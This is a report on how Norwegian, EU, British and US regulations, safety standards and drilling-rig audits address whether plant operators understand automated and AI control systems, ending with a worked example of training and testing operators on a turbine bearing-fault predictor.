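| Facilities Regulations, sections 32–34 | Fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems work independently of other systems | The independence requirement remains if these systems contain AI |

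Section 21 comes closest to requiring an explanation, and it covers conventional control as well as AI. On the warm afternoon when the platform's turbine slows down, a screen might show the falling speed but not the exhaust-temperature limit that caused it. The figures would be correct, but an inspector could fairly ask whether the information was easy to understand. Havtil does not specify how detailed an explanation of AI must be. A warning might be enough if it listed the vibration readings behind it and included a note that the predictor was unreliable below half load, even if nobody could follow the calculation.

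Havtil extends Section 16, which was written for risk analyses, to the results of AI systems. It says these results may be wrong because of errors from training, differences between training data and operating data, or outdated data. The platform's operator should therefore know the fault predictor's limits, such as whether it was trained on a different type of bearing, which is different from knowing its logic.

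Sections 31 and 23 concern what people can do, so a crew that could recognise and handle every failure of the predictor would meet the training requirement without knowing anything about neural networks. "At all times" is still demanding, since it includes a night shift with an alarm flood.

Section 5 is unusual because the regulation itself states what staff must know. For the overspeed trip, they must know that it exists, that it prevents the rotor from breaking apart, and how fast and reliably it has to act. Norwegian law is thus more explicit about what staff must know of a simple trip than of an opaque predictor, although it is the predictor's output that operators have to judge.

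Havtil's staff have gone further than the letter in describing what users need. Bergh writes in the conference slides *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety* that transparency and explainability include understanding how a system works, when it will work and when it will not. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), all Havtil employees, write that choosing a transparent model early in development is essential if AI is to support people's decisions in a safety-critical setting. Neither statement is law, but section 11 of the Framework Regulations requires companies to choose solutions that reduce uncertainty when they know too little about a technology's effects. If an interpretable predictor worked about as well as an opaque one, Havtil could reasonably use that section to ask why a company had bought the opaque one.

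Havtil has since enforced section 9 of the Facilities Regulations, the rule on new technology, in a case involving automated drilling. In February 2026 it ordered Vår Energi to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using automated drilling systems, and to show that the systems meet the requirements before using them (Havtil, *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations*, 2026).

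Havtil has also proposed changes to the guidelines in *Endringsforskrifter til høring 2026* (2026). The changes would recommend the standard IEC 63303 for the operator displays of control and safety systems. Companies qualifying new technology, including AI, would have to look for evidence of how well users and technology perform together. The changes would also recommend testing whether people can carry out their tasks safely in normal operation and in accidents, because the 2025 edition of the Norwegian working-environment standard NORSOK S-002 no longer contains the validation requirements of the 2018 edition. None of these changes would create a duty to explain an algorithm to the operator. Havtil reissued the proposals on 1 July in *Revidert høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2026) because some of the text on new technology had been missing. The deadline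 for comments was 1 October, and the changes were still proposals when it passed.

### Does the EU AI Act reach the turbine?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

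The Act does not cover conventional logic, because its definition of AI excludes rules written solely by people for a machine to carry out. The turbine's fuel selector and overspeed trip are therefore not AI systems, even if they are hard to understand.

A turbine in a power station passes the sector test on any ordinary reading, since it supplies electricity. Whether an AI system in the turbine is a safety component is harder to judge. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, which helps to interpret the Act but is not binding, describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as those that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. An AI system that detected gas leaks would fit both descriptions. An AI fuel controller could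 endanger people if it failed, but it might not fit the recital's description because the turbine cannot run without a fuel controller. The fault predictor's classification would depend on whether its supplier sold it to protect people or to plan maintenance.

It is also unclear whether offshore platforms belong to a sector that Annex III covers. Lootz and colleagues, who are Havtil staff, expect AI offshore to count as high-risk because energy production, transport and distribution are critical infrastructure. Their expectation is useful for planning, but it is not a ruling. Annex III is narrower, since it names the supply of gas but not of oil and covers only safety components. A platform that pumps gas to shore could reasonably be considered part of the gas supply, but it is difficult to include one that produces only oil.

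Norway is not in the EU, so the Act applies there only after the parties to the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, which extends much EU law to Norway, have added it to the agreement and Norway has put it into national law. The Norwegian government published a draft law for consultation in June 2025 and aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026. Offshore platforms may still fall outside the Act, because Norwegian governments have long maintained that the EEA Agreement does not extend to the continental shelf. A national law could cover them if its text made that clear.

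The high-risk duties do not yet apply in the EU either. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them:

| Date | High-risk systems covered | Example from a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III | AI that protects people or equipment in electricity or gas supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, where those laws require an outside assessment | AI as a safety component of certain pressure equipment |

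The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A fault predictor that a power station installed in 2026 might therefore never have to comply.

### What the Act asks of the person in charge

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not rule out systems that lack this ability.

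Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, do five things:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

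Only the first and third items require operators to understand something, namely the system's abilities and its output. An operator who knew that the bearing predictor missed one fault in five, and what its warnings meant, could satisfy both without knowing how it weighted the readings. The last item also requires engineers to design a safe state. If an AI system controlled the turbine's fuel and an operator stopped that system, either a conventional controller would have to take over or the turbine would have to trip.

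Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system according to the instructions, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and inform workers before introducing it at the workplace. The supplier has to make it possible to understand the system, and the company has to choose and train people who can use what the supplier provides, but these provisions don't require the operator personally to understand anything.

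The EU AI Act's strongest language about explanation is in Article 86, which gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation but expressly excludes critical infrastructure. The exclusion makes little difference to operators, because the right is meant for people such as job applicants and borrowers.

### Cyber-security agencies and the British regulator

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber-security centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a plant should use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail.

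The guidance is voluntary, but it is more specific to plants than the AI Act. It advises companies to teach staff about AI's risks, including the loss of manual skills, and to keep people responsible for safety. It also recommends against using large language models to make safety decisions. It treats poor explainability as a risk for the company to manage, but does not require operators to know how a model works. A company could meet its principles with an opaque fault predictor, as long as people checked its output and could run the turbine without it.

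Britain has no equivalent of Havtil's letter. HSE, which regulates offshore safety with the government's offshore environmental regulator, states that health and safety law sets goals regardless of technology, so companies must assess the risks of AI that affects safety at work and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Its statement applies to all workplaces and does not mention operators' understanding. Whittaker's *Regulating AI*, a law firm's summary of an earlier HSE position, lists transparency and explainability among the principles HSE considered key, but the current statement mentions neither.

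Older British law fills part of the gap. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to provide the information, instruction, training and supervision needed for safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. Offshore, a company must also submit a safety case, a document showing that it has identified the major hazards and controls them. If a platform's safety case relied on an operator to notice that an AI controller had failed, HSE could ask how the operator would know. The requirement to understand the controller would then come from the company's own safety case, and would depend heavily on the quality of that document and of the person who examines it.

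HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI, and to study how relying on AI for mental work affects people's performance in major-hazard industries. It has also examined AI in process safety with support from the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

### Nuclear operators have to pass an examination

The US rules for nuclear operators have the strongest requirement to understand decision logic. Under federal regulations (10 CFR Part 55), operators must hold a licence, and candidates take a written examination and an operating test. The written examination draws on a list of topics that includes the design and function of control and safety systems, their signals, interlocks and failure modes, and their automatic and manual features. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been revising its regulations under a 2025 executive order, so the details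 may change.

This is legally binding on individuals as well as companies. An equivalent examination on the platform could ask which of the five fuel demands controls the valve on a hot day, and what happens if three neighbouring thermocouples fail. For a learned predictor, examiners could ask about the inputs, the known limits and the response to a failure, but they could not ask the operator to state its rule, because nobody wrote one.

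British nuclear site licences have a similar effect but are less detailed. They require companies to use suitably qualified and experienced people for work that may affect safety, and to appoint authorised people to control certain operations. The company must decide what these people need to know and justify that decision to the regulator.

The NRC also publishes guidance for the staff who review control rooms. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, last revised in 2020) covers displays for automatic systems and how people interact with those systems. It supports transparency in the sense of letting operators see into the automation. A company may propose a design that departs from the guidelines if it can show that the design is acceptable.

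In 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI. They advise companies to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the system has, and to take account of human and organisational factors from the start. The principles are not regulations, and they do not require operators to take an exam on AI like the existing one on interlocks.

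### What the standards add

IEC 61511 (2016, amended 2017) is the standard with the clearest requirement on trips. It also limits the credit for an alarm response. Operators must be trained in how the safety instrumented system works, including its trip points, the action that follows, the hazard it protects against, and when they may use a bypass. Norway's guidelines are not binding, but they recommend IEC 61511 for active safety functions, so the requirement has real influence there.

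The second edition of IEC 61508, the more general functional-safety standard, dates from 2010. It grades safety functions in four levels of integrity and recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at the upper three. That advice predates modern machine learning and covers one narrow technique, so it offers little guidance on a model that predicts bearing failures.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, addresses AI and functional safety together. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that affects safety only indirectly, as the predictor does. It also separates AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards from AI that needs additional methods or has no adequate methods yet. It discusses transparency and explainability, among other properties, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. The committees have been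 developing a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Under alarm standards, operators need to know how to respond to each alarm. Under IEC 62682 (2022 edition), the company decides what the operator should do for each alarm and what will happen if they don't. The American standard ISA-18.2 (2016) takes a similar approach. EEMUA 191 reached its fourth edition in 2024. An operator who responds correctly fulfils the alarm's purpose, even without knowing why the limit is 600 °C rather than 590 °C.

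IEC 63303, published in 2024, covers how companies design, build and maintain operator displays to help people detect, diagnose and respond to abnormal situations. Diagnosis often requires knowing what the automation has done, so a display that hides the active fuel limit would make it harder. However, the standard largely leaves each company to decide during design what its displays show, so two companies could follow it and show their operators very different amounts of the automation's logic.

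### Can people do what the oversight rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies call for. Research shows that people often accept bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and that explanations do not reliably help. The policies can therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and shifting blame for its errors from the institution to the person overseeing it.

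Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that people could oversee it in the way proposed, before using it. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

Lootz and colleagues at Havtil report that many offshore developers and managers also consider their systems safe because a person will always be there to detect a failure and intervene. Some seemed unaware of research on how people lose track of automation when they monitor it for long periods. User representatives sometimes joined projects late or considered mainly normal operation. These observations come from audits and meetings and are not a count of how often the problems occur, but Havtil's staff have the authority to inspect the projects.

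One reply to Green's objection is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four: the overseer needs enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. A company can check whether its operators meet these conditions. An operator facing a compressor surge fails the first because there is no time to act. An operator with a week to question a bearing warning meets it, but may still lack access to the relevant facts if every reading comes through the same software.

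In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts much of the criticism. He argues that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so institutions should be designed to check them too, for example by requiring reasons for decisions and limiting how long anyone holds the role. The proposal suits a public authority better than a control room during a night shift. The nearest equivalent on a platform would be a regular review of the operator's decisions by someone outside the shift.

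Article 14 of the AI Act offers a partial answer, since it names automation bias and makes the supplier responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. But making operators aware of a bias does not remove it, and in some transparency experiments, people given more information agreed with the automation more often.

Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, such as those made in courts and welfare offices, where there is no equivalent of the turbine's independent trip. The objection is therefore weaker for AI control systems backed by such protection than for advisory systems, which can inform decisions that no trip will reverse, such as postponing an inspection.

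Based on its reading of section 9, Havtil asks companies to test people, AI and the organisation together, in failures and accidents as well as normal operation. Such tests would provide something close to the evidence Green wants. But Lootz and colleagues have so far found too little assessment of transparency, situation awareness, workload and trust, particularly in projects that expect people to monitor the AI and intervene.

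## How do plants build, test and maintain operators' understanding?

On two Norwegian drilling rigs, companies installed automation and relied on drillers to step in when it failed, but did little to help them understand it. According to the regulator's reports, some gaps in the drillers' understanding dated from design, others from training, and software updates added more.

### What drilling crews did not understand

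The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, now Havtil, visited the Transocean Enabler in October 2021 and the Askepott in March 2022. Both rigs were drilling for Equinor with software that automates parts of the work while a driller supervises. The auditors read procedures and risk analyses, watched demonstrations, and held 13 interviews for the first audit and 14 for the second.

According to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), the Askepott's software sometimes produced error messages or took unexpected actions that drillers found hard to understand. They could struggle to find out why the software had stopped and to return to automatic mode after a failure. In several operations, they also found it hard to predict what their own corrective commands would do, so an intervention could be little better than a guess,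 even though the company was relying on them as the backup. Some drillers said they were losing their "feel" for the well now that they monitored more than they drilled.

Crews on the Askepott and the Enabler knew little about the risks of switching between manual and automatic control, but they had opposite habits. The Askepott's drillers switched to manual control when they doubted the software or when it was too slow to meet their performance targets. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) records that some interviewees said people on the Enabler were reluctant to take manual control. Counting takeovers would have made the two crews look very different, even though both lacked the same knowledge.

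*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) studied two automated drilling projects through interviews with 27 people from oil companies, rigs, suppliers and service companies, along with human-factors experts. The answers fell into five themes: interfaces and collaboration, too many alarms, understanding the system, technological optimism versus users' needs, and competence and training. Drillers could lose track of what the automation would do next, and did not always understand the calculations behind its actions. They sometimes left it off when it would have worked well. When it reached its operating limits and switched itself off, they had to choose the next step with a poor understanding of the situation.

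Nobody tested the drillers' understanding in any of this work. Auditors look for breaches, so their reports cover failures more than what crews understood well, and many of Holen and colleagues' interviewees were not drillers. Still, the same complaints came up in the audits and the interviews. Three of the Askepott auditors, Bergh, Teigen and Dørum, later published their own analysis. *CRIOP*, a manual for checking control rooms (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), quotes its conclusion that both development projects and operations pay too little attention to human factors.

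### Designing for a takeover

Safety-critical task analysis starts from the jobs in which a mistake could cause a major accident or fail to stop one. An analyst divides each job into steps and asks what information the person needs, what could go wrong and how much time there is. Johnsen and Park want companies to base displays, procedures, responsibilities and training on the answers. For the platform's export compressor, part of an analysis might cover taking over the recycle valve after a flow transmitter fails:

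| Step | What the operator needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | A mark showing that the flow reading is invalid | The last good value stays on the screen |
| See what the surge controller is doing | Its mode and the valve's actual position | The screen shows only the commanded position |
| Take control of the valve | A control that bypasses the failed signal | The valve jumps when the mode changes |
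| Keep enough gas flowing | Pressures, speed and a safe minimum valve opening | The operator closes the valve to restore exports |
| Return to automatic | Confirmation that the flow reading is valid again | The controller resumes from an old value |

The mistake in the second row contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Johnsen and colleagues recount that an indicator showed the command sent to a relief valve but not the valve's position, and operators did not realise the valve had stuck open.

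An analysis can also show that a person should not have the job. If the compressor could surge before anyone finished the second step, the controller should open the valve automatically when it loses the flow signal. The operator then needs to know why the valve opened and how to return it to normal. *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations* (Johnsen and Winge, 2023) cites a comparison in which automating well control reduced the risk of human failure by about 90 per cent. That figure came from an analysis of the design, which still needed testing in operation.

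KCA Deutag, the drilling contractor on the Askepott, had done no task analysis for the new software. Drillers had to enter related settings in two systems, which displayed the same quantities, such as drilling speed, differently. Some added applications could not raise an alarm, so the driller learned of a problem only when someone telephoned from shore.

*Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine papers on petroleum automation. It recommends that a command always produce the same response, and that the system save the point at which an operator left normal operation so that returning is easy. Both features would have helped the Askepott's drillers. In *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, Park also wants displays that help people recognise when automation is approaching its limits.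 On the turbine, that would mean showing how close the exhaust temperature is to its limit before the limit starts to restrict the fuel.

Operators can find problems in a prototype that its designers miss. Holen and colleagues describe a pipe-handling robot that a supplier developed without enough help from users. The drilling crew refused to use it, and the company sent it back to shore. In one of the two projects the researchers studied, a flexible contract let the developers change the design as users discovered new needs. Human-factors experts told the researchers that projects often bring in such expertise only for the last 10 per cent of the work, when the basic design is fixed.

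However, user workshops do not replace analysis. The auditors praised the series of workshops held for the Enabler's software, but the contractor could not produce an analysis of the screens for the rig. A driller who tries a prototype for an afternoon can point out a confusing button, but probably cannot predict how months of monitoring will affect their attention.

Saghafian and colleagues found few empirical studies of specific design measures, so there is little direct evidence about which ones work. Estimates of the share of accidents caused by poor design, often cited in support of early human-factors work, range from 40 to 80 per cent, and Johnsen and Park concede that the uneven quality of investigations makes the share hard to estimate. Even a reliable figure would not show how many accidents a task analysis prevents. The financial argument for early work is simpler. In Johnsen and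 colleagues' illustration, a change that costs 10 to 100 dollars during analysis costs 10,000 to 100,000 once the system is in operation.

### Practising the failures

The drilling crews wanted more training, especially simulator practice in situations near the automation's limits, and they lacked team training in simulators. Some suppliers told Holen and colleagues that nobody would need training once robots arrived. Neither project had a suitable standard for the competence required, and because crews rotated, untrained people sometimes went offshore to use the systems.

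The Askepott's crew took courses before the software was finished, and the material did not match what they later found on the rig. Training on board was mostly help with individual problems, with no set level of skill to reach. Long periods could pass between uses of the automation, and the contractor had no programme to maintain skills. On the Enabler, people who joined after the installation received little practical training, and the contractor did not require temporary staff to know the system.

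A company can't put a working compressor into surge to train its crew, so it needs a simulator. Exercises for the turbine should include failures that raise an alarm, such as a controller that switches itself to manual, and failures that don't, such as a flow reading that freezes at a plausible value. They should also include correct behaviour that looks odd, such as the exhaust-temperature limit slowing the machine on a warm day, when the right response may be to leave the automation alone. If every exercise contained a fault, operators would learn to expect one and take over too readily.

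Operators can practise some manual control on the real machine, such as small load changes in calm conditions with the trips active. The simulator is the place to practise controlling the recycle valve near surge. The company has to choose how often to repeat these exercises. It could start with every three months, then adjust the interval based on how much operators forget between sessions.

The case for failure drills in this industry is based more on reasoning than on measured results. Johnsen and Winge call for them because irregular situations cannot be created on a working rig. Holen and colleagues cite simulated drilling in which the risk of error rose with the degree of automation. This shows that operators need help, but not that drills provide it. Developers and operators in one of their projects valued a full-scale training simulator, but nobody compared crews who had used it with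 crews who had not.

Training also compensates poorly for bad design. Johnsen and colleagues rank safety measures in five levels, from removing the hazard to wearing protective equipment, and put training fourth. If operators repeatedly confuse two modes in the simulator, the company should change the screen before it schedules another course.

### Handovers, overrides and updates

An operator coming on shift needs to know which loops are in manual, which limits are active, what technicians have bypassed and which warnings remain open. If the software has changed since their last shift, they also need to know what it now does differently. On the Askepott, crews passed instructions for updated software to the next shift, but nobody revised the written procedures. An incomplete explanation could spread to every crew this way, as the mistaken note about the brass rods may have on the Ocean Ranger.

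Records of overrides can reveal misunderstandings if they include reasons. An operator may override the automation because it is wrong, because they misunderstand it or because production is behind schedule. A useful entry would record what the operator expected the system to do, what it did and why they intervened. If five operators write that they expected the pressure target to raise the turbine's speed while the temperature limit was active, the company knows that it needs to improve its training or change a display. Holen and colleagues report that the petroleum industry has no established system for collecting and analysing minor incidents with automation.

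The Enabler's software had about 300 updates, fixes and improvements between installation and the audit. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that engineers had mainly assessed the internal risk of each change. It was unclear how they had dealt with the effects of the updates on drilling, individually or combined.

Retraining everyone after each update would be impractical, because at one hour per update every driller would have spent 300 hours on retraining. A company can instead sort updates by their effect on the operator. A fix that changes nothing the operator sees or does needs only a record, while a new screen or command needs a briefing before the next shift uses it. If the system will act differently in the same situation, the company should also test whether operators can predict the new behaviour.

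To classify an update to a learned model, engineers have to run the old and new versions on the same recorded data and find the cases where their outputs differ. The company also needs to repeat its checks after a turbine overhaul. Johnsen and Park list models that have lost accuracy over time and not been corrected among the "error traps" that make mistakes more likely.

### How can a company test understanding?

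Operators who say they understand the automation may be confident without understanding it. In a prediction test, an instructor shows them a situation and asks what the system will do next. For example, if the exhaust is at its temperature limit and the operator raises the pressure target, the correct prediction is that the fuel will not increase.

An operator could give that answer for the wrong reason, such as thinking the fuel valve has stuck. A second case, in which the air cools and the target stays high, can separate the two explanations. Only an operator who understands the limit, rather than blaming the valve, will expect the turbine to accelerate. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, include the accuracy of mental models among their measures of successful human performance, along with workload and situation awareness.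 Prediction tests are one way to measure that accuracy.

To test situation awareness, an instructor can freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask which calculation controls the fuel, whether the surge margin is growing or shrinking, and what will happen in the next minute. The instructor then compares the answers with the simulator's records. Mica Endsley developed this method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, for aviation in the 1980s. It avoids a weakness of the Halden experiments on nuclear displays, which relied on people's ratings of their own awareness. But blanking the screens makes it partly a memory test. An operator who cannot recall the exact discharge pressure may know where to look for it, so questions about causes and trends are fairer than questions about numbers.

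In a scenario trial, the crew handles a complete event in the simulator while observers record when they notice it, what they do and whether the plant stays within limits. This test is closest to the real task, but it does not isolate understanding. A crew can succeed by following a good procedure, or fail because two people each thought the other had opened the valve. Running all three tests on the same fault helps show whether the crew misunderstood the logic, missed the machine's state or could not act in time.

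The drilling audits and interviews do not show whether people who pass such tests handle real failures better. A company could partly answer this by comparing test scores with later performance on simulated faults that were not in the test. If high scorers did no better, the test would be measuring the wrong knowledge.

### CRIOP and human readiness levels

CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis) is a Norwegian method for checking whether a control room can handle everything from start-up to an emergency. The first version appeared in 1990. The 2025 edition adds material on remote operation, AI and human control, including an appendix on cooperation between people and AI.

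A CRIOP analysis has three parts. The company first defines the scope, gathers documents and chooses the participants. The group then uses checklists to compare the control room with good practice in areas such as alarms, procedures and training, which Johnsen and colleagues call "work as imagined". Finally, operators, designers and managers examine selected scenarios to explore "work as done", or how people would really carry out the task. They make recommendations to address the weaknesses they find, then follow up on those recommendations. The workshops usually take two to five days, and the whole analysis takes 10 to 30 working days. Johnsen and colleagues recommend repeating it during design and again in operation.

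Projects that cannot use the full checklists can use a shortlist of ten questions that covers the essentials. One is whether there is a task analysis that includes the danger of operators falling out of the loop. Others are whether displays and alarms support situation awareness, whether users have tested the system, and whether training is based on users' tasks and possible incidents.

On the platform, a CRIOP group could discuss the turbine slowing down on a warm afternoon and discover that no screen shows which limit is active. That would be a valuable finding from a few days' work. The company would still need simulator tests, because experienced people discussing a scenario around a table have more time and fewer distractions than one operator on a night shift.

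The evidence for CRIOP is mainly its long use. Companies have applied it to projects such as Yggdrasil and to an autonomous ferry in Stockholm. Johnsen and colleagues describe how collisions and injuries on offshore supply vessels fell after captains and others formed a working group, as an example of what cooperation between workers, managers and regulators can achieve. This supports involving the workforce, but the group did not test CRIOP, and other changes may have contributed to the fall.

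In 2019, an independent check of the Askepott's software identified problems with its screens. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that KCA Deutag soon closed the matter, partly by citing a CRIOP analysis that the supplier had carried out. KCA Deutag did not know what the analysis contained and could not obtain it. Later updates made mostly minor changes to the graphics, and the problems remained.

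A project can also finish its technology long before anyone knows whether people can use it, a problem that human readiness levels are meant to address. Engineers already rate technology on a nine-step scale developed by NASA, from basic principles to proven operation. An American standard published in 2021 adds nine matching levels for human use. At levels 1 to 3, a project defines what people need and how they will interact with the system. At levels 4 to 6, it tests prototypes in increasingly realistic conditions. Levels 7 to 9 cover full tests with representative users, approval, and successful operation with continued monitoring. The standard sets questions and criteria for each level but does not prescribe a method.

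Johnsen and Aminoff applied the scale to an autonomous ferry project after much of the early work was complete. The technology had reached level 4 or 5, but the project only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. Part of the gap arose because the team had done extensive work on human factors without documenting it systematically. The team met the first two levels by adding to its existing material.

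The assessment gave the team a list of missing work and measures for later tests. It cannot show whether the ferry became safer, because there was no comparison project and the researchers who did the assessment were also promoting the scale. The scale would have been relevant on the Askepott, though, because level 7 requires tests with representative users in real operating conditions before a system is put into wider use. Equinor based the software's first use on a factory test of hardware and software made for another installation. It then skipped the evaluation planned after the first three rigs and adopted the software on at least eight.

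### What does "meaningful human control" add to oversight?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and researchers later applied it to cars. Johnsen and Park use it for plants where people, given human abilities and limits, can control staff, technology and organisation together well enough to prevent accidents. They contrast this with oversight under the EU's AI Act, which they treat as a matter of system design.

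A tired driller under pressure to save seconds may not use an override button well, even if the button satisfies someone checking the design. Drillers on the Enabler could stay in the operator's chair for three to six hours, and sometimes for a whole shift, and the company measured their work against 28 detailed targets in minutes and seconds. Johnsen and Park would also examine night work, staffing, suppliers and software changes. After an accident, they would have investigators find out what people saw and understood, and how the design contributed, before attributing the accident to human error.

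The contrast is less sharp than Johnsen and Park suggest, because the Act's duties also cover the training and support of the people in charge. Their main additions are the organisation of work and learning from incidents. They based the idea on literature, accident cases and discussions with experts, and they do not say how much control is enough. A company would have to set its own limits, such as two hours at the controls before a break, and test whether operators still notice faults at the end of that time.

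### Introducing a fault predictor on the turbine

Suppose the platform's company buys the bearing-fault predictor and has 12 operators to prepare. All the thresholds and results in this example are illustrative.

Each operator spends four hours learning how bearings fail, what the predictor measures and what it cannot detect. The predictor uses vibration, bearing temperature and exhaust temperature. It has no reading from the oil cooler, is unreliable below half load and cannot warn early enough to be useful when a fault develops in minutes. It shows a warning, no warning or "no valid result", and operators learn that "no warning" does not mean the bearing is healthy. They spend another four hours in the simulator on false warnings, missed faults and failed sensors.

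A one-hour test then presents 20 recorded cases. For each, the operator predicts which of the three results the tool will show and gives a reason. The pass mark is 16. If the cases are independent, the chance of passing depends on the operator's true accuracy as follows:

| Predictions the operator gets right in the long run | Chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 5 per cent |
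| 80 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 96 per cent |

The pass mark separates good understanding from poor fairly well, but not from middling. Five of the cases are outside the predictor's limits, and the operator must also get at least four of these right, so that nobody can pass by learning only how the tool behaves in normal conditions. If most operators fail the same case, the company should suspect the display or the tool. Some learned models may be too erratic for anyone to predict, and the company should find this out before the platform relies on one.

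Before the trial, engineers run the predictor on records of 30 past bearing faults that its developers did not use for training. If it detects 27, its detection rate on those records is 90 per cent, but with so few faults the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is above about 76 per cent.

The predictor then runs alongside existing practice for six months, and the company does not cancel or postpone any inspection because of it. For the first three months, only an engineer ashore sees the results, so the crew's findings provide a fair comparison. The engineer still passes on any warning that suggests immediate danger. For the last three months, the operators see the results too. The company continues only if the tool gives no more than two false warnings a month and has a valid result for at least 95 per cent of running hours. The trial may include only one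 or two real faults, so it can show whether the tool gives too many false warnings or is unreliable, but it provides little evidence of how well the tool detects faults.

Operators need to know in advance when to stop using the tool, because they might otherwise argue about it while a bearing deteriorates:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| A vibration or temperature input is invalid for more than an hour | Switch off until a technician has repaired and checked it |
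| More than three false warnings in 30 days | Switch off until engineers find the cause |
| The predictor misses a fault that it should have detected | Switch off and review all recent results |
| An overhaul or a change of bearing type | Keep off until engineers have checked it on the changed machine |
| A new version that the crew has not yet been tested on | Return to the previous version |

The screen must show when the tool is off, because an operator could mistake an empty panel for "no warning". The existing inspections must also be able to continue without the tool.

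After an update, engineers run the old and new versions on the same 200 recorded cases. If 14 results differ, a new test of 20 random cases has a more than one-in-five chance of including none of them, and operators could then pass with their old knowledge. The retest should therefore contain ten changed cases and ten unchanged ones.

The initial training and testing take nine hours per operator, or 108 hours for the crew. Each retest takes an hour and a half per operator, or 18 hours for the crew, so four updates a year would add 72 hours. The company may accept fewer updates, or conclude that the predictor saves too little to justify the time.

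The tool also competes with alarms for screen space and operators' attention. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway audited alarm systems at 54 Norwegian offshore installations and land plants in 2021, according to its *Responsibility, expertise and maintenance with control room alarm management systems*. Johnsen and Winge report that only one installation received no remarks. A warning that a bearing may fail in three weeks can go on the list that operators review at each handover instead of sounding a horn, which leaves the alarm screen for events that need a response within minutes.

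Passing the test may make operators too confident, especially if the predictor then works well for months. The company can check for this by asking them to mark each of their test answers as certain or uncertain. An operator who scores 17 out of 20 but is certain about all three wrong answers may need more help than one who scores 15 and knows which answers were guesses. Repeating the simulator exercises with faults that the predictor misses would show whether operators still look at the bearing readings when it gives no warning.
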